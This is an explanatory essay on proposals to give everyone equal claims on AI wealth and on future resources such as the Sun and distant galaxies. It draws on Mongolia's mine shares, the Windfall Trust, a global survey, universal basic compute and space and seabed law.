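Mongolia promised its citizens shares in a mine that had not yet earned anything. Before the 2008 election, both main parties offered every citizen up to 1.5 million tugrik from the country's minerals. The state later set aside part of Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state company with a huge coal deposit in the Gobi desert. Each citizen was to have 1,072 shares with a nominal value of 933 tugrik per share, or about 1 million tugrik in all (roughly $750 in 2012).

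Politicians didn't want to wait for the profits, so in 2011 the company took a $350 million advance for coal from a Chinese buyer, Chalco. Much of the money went towards monthly cash payments to citizens. These payments stopped in 2012, but the company spent years repaying the advance with coal that it could otherwise have sold for cash. The government also repeatedly postponed plans to list the company on a foreign stock exchange, which would have given the shares a market price.

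Before the 2012 election, the state bought back shares from elderly and disabled people, paying each person 1 million tugrik. Citizens who kept all of their shares waited about eight years for a first dividend of 90 tugrik a share. That came to 96,480 tugrik (about $34) per person, less than a tenth of what the sellers had received. Later dividends have been larger, but the state still owns most of the company, so the government has more say over payouts than citizens do.

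## Equal claims for everyone on Earth, and on resources not yet reached

Mongolia could promise its people shares in a coal mine because the coal was in Mongolia, but most countries have no large AI company whose shares they could promise. The Sanders bill, OpenAI's fund and the Trump accounts would all pay Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026), by a British member of parliament, calls for a similar national fund in Britain. A government without AI companies could buy foreign shares for its citizens, as Norway's does, but it would need money to buy them. In a country where income averages $1,000 a year, giving everyone $1,000 of shares would cost a year's national income.

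### National or worldwide

The case for limiting the payment to one country's citizens is practical. A state already has a tax office, courts and a register of citizens, and its voters can punish a government that cuts the payment. A worldwide fund would start with none of these. It would also look expensive to the people who had to approve it. If Congress sent abroad a tenth of the $350 billion that the Sanders bill might release each year, each American would lose $103 a year and each person elsewhere would gain about $4.50.

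Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, argues for a global dividend on much the same ground as Sanders, that AI rests on humanity's shared knowledge. She suggests a bargain in which AI companies get the broad copyright exemptions they want and everyone else gets an income. She also expects poor countries to lose their usual way of growing richer. Factories moved to them because labour was cheap, and if machines undercut even the lowest wages, the factories can move back. She cites an estimate by the consulting firm PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030, with only $1.7 trillion going to the Global South outside China.

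Shared knowledge is a good reason to include everyone, but it justifies equal shares only if people treat it as an inheritance. If they treated it as work that deserves wages, a prolific novelist would get more than someone who had never written anything.

Some plans with worldwide aims are vague about who would hold the claim. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* proposes several charges, including 10% to 15% of an AI developer's revenue above $1 billion. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would owe between $4.9 billion and $7.4 billion even if it made a loss. This fixes one weakness of the Windfall Clause, but Equal Right, a campaign group, leaves open whether the fund would pay people by state, by nation or across the world. The Global Justice Fund, described in the Global Justice Project's *Chapter 2. How to Get There*, would finance education, health and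 climate infrastructure, so people would benefit from spending in their country without owning anything.

### The Windfall Trust

The Windfall Trust, now the name of an organisation, was first the name of a sketch by O'Keefe and colleagues. In the sketch, everyone alive (or perhaps every adult) is an equal beneficiary. The trustees could pay out the windfall or invest some of it for future generations. They could also offer to buy the company, perhaps after a majority of beneficiaries, about four billion people, voted to agree.

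The Future of Life Institute took up the idea and worked on the trust's legal structure, investment rules and payout formula. It began turning the project into a separate nonprofit in late 2024, according to the institute's *The Windfall Trust*.

Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the organisation, thinks companies could too easily avoid a clause tied to profits. To raise money, she suggests obtaining shares early in AI companies and their suppliers, and having governments pass on part of their taxes on capital or on AI's productivity gains. She also suggests that AI providers make large companies pay into the fund if they replace much of their workforce, and cut off those that refuse. This would work only if no rival provider was willing to serve those companies.

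She expects governments to act mainly in a crisis, as they did in 1944, when 44 countries met at Bretton Woods and designed the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. This is a problem for an advance guarantee, because everyone may know who the winners are by the time a crisis comes. She proposes having a draft ready before then.

The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes assets that would belong to all of humanity. Payments would go to the poorest people first, to create a steadily rising income floor.

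O'Keefe and colleagues propose several trusts in different countries, so that a company could stop paying any trust that a government had seized or corrupted. They also sketch an alternative fund that would make grants instead of paying individuals. Its managers could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own country, and no country could receive more than a fixed amount. Equal payments leave less room for favouritism, but the trustees would still need a list of everyone alive. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Governments would also have a reason to exaggerate their populations. In Nigeria, where the federal government shares out revenue partly by population, states have long accused one another of inflating their census counts.

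Yelizarova prefers the model of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, which shares casino revenue among its members. Each member gets $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year, under a legal entitlement that Alaskans lack, and the tribe holds children's money in trust until they grow up. But the tribe has only thousands of members and knows exactly who they are.

The organisation now works on policy rather than running a fund, and it is not known to pay anyone a dividend. It has published a collection of policy proposals, which the Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents as a starting point for governments, and it wants to help individual countries write plans for economic disruption. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls the organisation a "policy accelerator".

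### Equal shares or the poorest first

In the 2060 example, the Windfall Clause raises $488 billion in a year when the world has about 10 billion people, so an equal share is $49. That would add 7% to the income of someone living on $2 a day, and less than 0.1% to the income of an American earning $60,000. If the trust gave everything to the poorest billion people, each would get $488, about two-thirds of a year's income at $2 a day.

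A rising floor concentrates the money further. If person *i* has income *yᵢ* and the trust has a budget *B*, the trustees look for the floor *f* at which

$$\sum_i \max(0,\,f-y_i)=B.$$

Suppose three people earn $300, $600 and $1,500, and the trust has $500. It spends $300 to raise the first person to $600, then splits the remaining $200 between the first two, so both have $700. Equal shares would give each person $167 and leave the poorest with $467.

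Applied strictly, the formula cuts the payment to a person below the floor by a dollar for every extra dollar they earn. The trustees would also have to know the incomes of people paid in cash, such as vegetable sellers. They could avoid both problems by paying the same sum to everyone in the poorest districts, which is close to Yelizarova's plan to begin with the poorest communities.

Starting with the poorest does more good per dollar, but it weakens the guarantee for everyone else. A bus driver in Brazil might wait decades, and the fund could lose its money or its support before then. The trust's founding document could reduce this risk by naming everyone as an equal owner from the start and stating how large the fund must be before it pays the next group.

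### A survey in 64 countries

In 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project, working with the Windfall Trust, asked 1,041 people in 64 countries about sharing AI's wealth. Participants answered questions and also voted on one another's written answers. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* gives these results:

| Question | Most common answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
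| Why share AI's benefits? | AI rests on shared human knowledge: 46% | Compensation for lost jobs: 32%; payment for personal data: 13% |
| What should your community get if AI automates many jobs? | Free public services: 57% | Direct cash: 10% |
| How should a global AI fund deliver help? | Cash straight to people: 67% | Government grants or better services: 9% |
| Who should get the money if there isn't much? | More for fewer people in real need: 55% | |
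| Which regions should come first? | The poorest, even if AI didn't cause their poverty: 64% | |
| Who should run a new fund? | A small team of experts: 52% | |
| Who should run it at global scale? | A large representative council: 69% | |

These answers support paying the poorest first, at least while money is short. The reasons people gave also matter for the design, because compensation for lost jobs suggests temporary help for the people who lost them, while a shared inheritance suggests a permanent payment to everyone. Compensation was the more popular reason in the Middle East and North Africa and, by a narrow margin, in Europe.

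The answers about cash and public services seem to conflict. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want services but don't trust governments to provide them. In the survey, 56% distrusted their government, and corruption was the most common worry about a fund. People may also have thought that a distant fund could send cash more easily than run a hospital. When asked how to choose the council, 48% preferred expertise, 34% elections and 11% appointment by governments.

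Given a choice between a society with guaranteed jobs and one with guaranteed incomes, 52% of respondents chose jobs and 39% chose incomes, so a dividend would not give most of them the future they preferred.

The sample has an average of 16 people per country, so it shows little about any single country. The recruiting company, Prolific, matched the sample to the population of each world region, but 67% of participants were under 35, and everyone needed reliable internet access. The survey therefore excluded poor people without that access, who would be among the first to receive money from the fund.

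### A slice of the computing power

If machines do most of the work, people might prefer to own part of the computing power that runs them. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Sam Altman wondered whether "universal basic compute" might replace a basic income. Everyone would get a share of a future AI model's computing power and could use it, sell it or donate it to a cause such as cancer research.

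If the world had 80 million advanced AI chips and divided a tenth of their capacity equally among eight billion people, each person would get nearly nine hours a year on one chip, worth about $26 at a rental price of $3 an hour. A claim to a fixed fraction of the world's capacity would grow with the industry, whereas a claim to nine hours on today's chips would soon be almost worthless, because newer chips do the same work much more cheaply.

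Most poor people would probably sell their share of computing power, which would leave them with a cash payment that depended on the resale price. People who kept theirs would also need electricity, an internet connection and a good model. The company that owned the model could limit what they did with it, and the country that hosted the data centre could cut off foreigners. Altman suggested the idea without a plan for who would give up the capacity. The share seems to have the greatest advantage over a cash dividend for people who have a use for the computing power and might otherwise be unable to get it at any price.

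### Dividing the Sun

The same reasoning extends to energy in space. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so an economy with solar panels in orbit around the Sun could grow vastly larger than today's. In 2016, The Conversation's *All of humanity should share in the space mining boom* had already argued that everyone should receive a dividend from asteroid mining as a part-owner of a global commons.

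*Splitting the Sun Equally*, a short sketch from 2026, would give each person one nine-billionth of the Sun's output. Its author thinks the idea probably came from the philosopher William MacAskill, in a podcast that January. One share would be about 42 million gigawatts, or roughly 2,000 times humanity's current energy use. Four shares would equal all the sunlight that falls on Earth.

Anyone could collect their own share without paying. A company that wanted more would have to rent other people's shares through a public register, where each owner would set a price and the company would get the cheapest share available. The author worries that this would slow down early projects, even though a company that collected 1% of the Sun's light would be taking energy nobody else was using. But with nine billion shares on offer and few buyers, the rent would be close to zero at first, so early builders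 would lose little and nobody would earn much from their share until space became crowded. A bigger danger is that employers would demand cheap use of workers' shares as a condition of hiring them.

### Two galaxies each

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach. The expansion of the universe will carry the rest away too fast for even a ship travelling at nearly the speed of light to catch them. If 10 billion people shared the reachable galaxies equally, each would get two, containing about 200 billion stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that there are about 10 billion reachable galaxies, which would give each person one.

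*If stars were given out today* calculates that dividing the Milky Way's stars by present wealth would give people one star for every $4,500 they own. Elon Musk, with $432 billion at the end of 2024, would get about 100 million stars, while someone without savings would get none. An equal division among 10 billion people would give everyone ten.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, comes close to proposing personal claims of this kind. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* criticises the scenario's epilogue for letting people sell their claims on space, because the rich of the 2030s could end up owning most of the galaxies permanently. Defenders could reply that even one galaxy is far more than anyone needs. The critic answers that people with more energy can live longer, so a person with 1,000 galaxies could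 live about 1,000 times as long as a person with one. If energy is the only limit on lifespan, as this argument requires, inequality in space would be much worse than inequality in luxuries.

MacAskill and Moorhouse focus on preventing anyone from seizing these resources before an agreement. They apply the insurance argument for early guarantees to the United States and China, each of which, they argue, should prefer a guaranteed 20% of what superintelligence brings to a 20% chance of everything. This argument doesn't require equal shares, and neither does a related one from Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, that future owners should satisfy a wide range of people's wishes wherever this takes only a tiny fraction of total resources.

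Bostrom has also proposed letting investors all over the world buy shares in the companies that build very advanced AI. This is further from equal claims because, although people in every country could become owners, they would need money to invest. A commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* objects that the proposal would make it seem legitimate for founders and early investors to own much of the universe.

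### Who counts as one person

The size of an equal share depends on how many people have a claim, and that number will change over millions of years. If the register of claimants closes on a certain date, a child born the next day gets nothing except by inheritance, as happened in the Alaska Native corporations. If it stays open, every birth makes everyone's share smaller, and countries with more children collect more.

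One solution is to release the resources in stages. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue*, the AI 2040 team floated distributing 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. Using Ord's figure, 10 billion people would each get a fifth of a galaxy in the first round. If 100 billion people were alive a century later, each would get a fiftieth of a galaxy in the second. The critique instead proposes distributing by distance, starting with everything within 1,000 light-years. That region contains roughly ten million stars, or one for every thousand people.

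Copied minds are a harder problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if each running copy of an AI had a vote, power would go to whichever AIs copied themselves fastest. Equal payments would have the same effect. Suppose a fund pays $10 trillion a year to 10 billion people, or $1,000 each, and a copied mind costs $10 a year to run. Each copy then brings in a profit of $990, so people keep making them until there are a trillion claimants and the payment has fallen to $10. If *P* is the total payout, *N* the number of claimants and *c* the yearly cost of a copy, copying stops only when

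$$\frac{P}{N}=c.$$

An equal claim would therefore shrink to the cost of running the cheapest mind that counts as a person.

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* suggests treating a person and their copies as one claimant. That works while the copies are alike, but it would be unfair to a copy that had lived its own life for fifty years. The rule also doesn't cover new AI systems that a person has trained to share his or her aims. Excluding every AI would be simpler, but MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious, and that society could make grave mistakes in either direction.

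A better rule might require anyone who creates a mind to give it part of their own claim. Nobody would then gain extra money by copying a mind, and the new mind would start with something. Applying the same rule to ordinary children would punish large families, so the law would still have to distinguish a child from a copy.

### Selling a galaxy for $100

A claim on another galaxy would pay nothing in its owner's lifetime, because even Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light-years away. Someone behind on the rent would gladly sell such a claim, as many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers. If the claims sold for $100 each, a buyer could acquire all 10 billion for $1 trillion, less than the market value of several companies today.

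The AI 2040 team considered making people wait before they could sell their claims. The critic would ban sales altogether, along with loans against the claim and thousand-year leases, and compares this to the bans on selling organs or signing away Social Security benefits. A ban makes sense for a share of the Sun, because the owner could still rent it out. It is harder to defend for a galaxy that will never earn its owner any rent, because it would stop a poor person from exchanging a remote benefit for $100 they need now.

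### Whoever gets there first

A claim on unreached resources also has to be enforceable against whoever reaches them first. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that sending a one-kilogram probe to each of 10 billion galaxies at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. They think the first arrivals could probably keep what they took, because a cloud of dust around a star would destroy an attacker travelling at that speed. Whoever launches first might therefore permanently determine how these resources are divided.

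Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses how SpaceX's Starship rocket could soon give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use this to lock rivals out of space. Parrack expects it to build the means to do this but not use them.

*On Owning Galaxies* is more pessimistic. It rejects the idea that property rights will survive superintelligence and let people trade AI shares for galaxies. If this view is right, equal claims would fail along with all other property claims.

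Courts may struggle to control a company with windfall profits on Earth, and they could not control a settler in Andromeda, because news that the settler had broken the rules would take 2.5 million years to arrive. The rules would have to be enforced before launch or by something sent with the ship. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour a treaty that would allow missions beyond the Solar System only with broad international consent. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* considers sending a superintelligent monitor with each mission. This might work across any distance, but whoever designed the monitors could give themselves control of every settlement.

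### What "common heritage" has meant in law

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", although Henriksen, of the National Space Society, notes that countries benefit from space very unequally today. The treaty also forbids states to claim territory there. The United States, Russia and China have all joined, and none has claimed the Moon. But the treaty doesn't specify who owns ore once it has been mined. A 2015 US law gives American companies ownership of whatever they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, American-led principles that at least sixty countries have signed since 2020, but not China or Russia, also treat mining as compatible with the treaty. So far the treaty has kept powerful states from claiming territory in space without making any country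 share what it gains there.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further and declares the Moon, the other planets and the asteroids the "common heritage of mankind". Its members must set up rules for mining once mining is about to become feasible. O'Brien, in *Beyond UNISPACE*, thinks that time has come, and quotes the agreement's aim of "an equitable sharing by all States Parties in the benefits". Under this wording, shares would go to governments rather than people, and they could be equitable without being equal. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Only 17 countries remained after Saudi Arabia left in January 2024. In 2020 President Trump told American officials to object if anyone treated the agreement as binding on countries outside it.

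The common heritage principle has come closest to working for the deep seabed, which the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea reserves for mankind as a whole. The International Seabed Authority has issued about thirty exploration contracts, and its members include China, Russia, India and Japan. Its finance committee has studied formulas that would divide mining revenue according to each country's population, with more for poorer countries. These are probably the closest any official body has come to a per-capita claim on resources nobody owns. But after thirty years the Authority had no mining revenue to divide.

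Most rich countries stayed out until a 1994 agreement relaxed the mining rules, and the United States never joined. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law. Within days a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, applied through its American subsidiary to mine part of the Pacific without the Authority's permission. In January 2026 the US government shortened its procedure for such permits. The Authority's members can protest but cannot easily stop a mining ship with American backing.

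Powerful states seem more willing to accept limits while those limits barely affect them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on space by around 2027, and suggest restrictions that would take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Making the terms temporary could also help. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began in 1964 under interim agreements, which made it easier to get countries other than the United States to join.

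Based on the IMF's figure for 2026, the 1% threshold would be about $1.3 trillion. The Space Foundation, an American nonprofit, valued the space economy at $613 billion in 2024, but much of that came from services such as satellite television and navigation. Drafters would have to exclude such services, or the restrictions could take effect long before anyone mined an asteroid.
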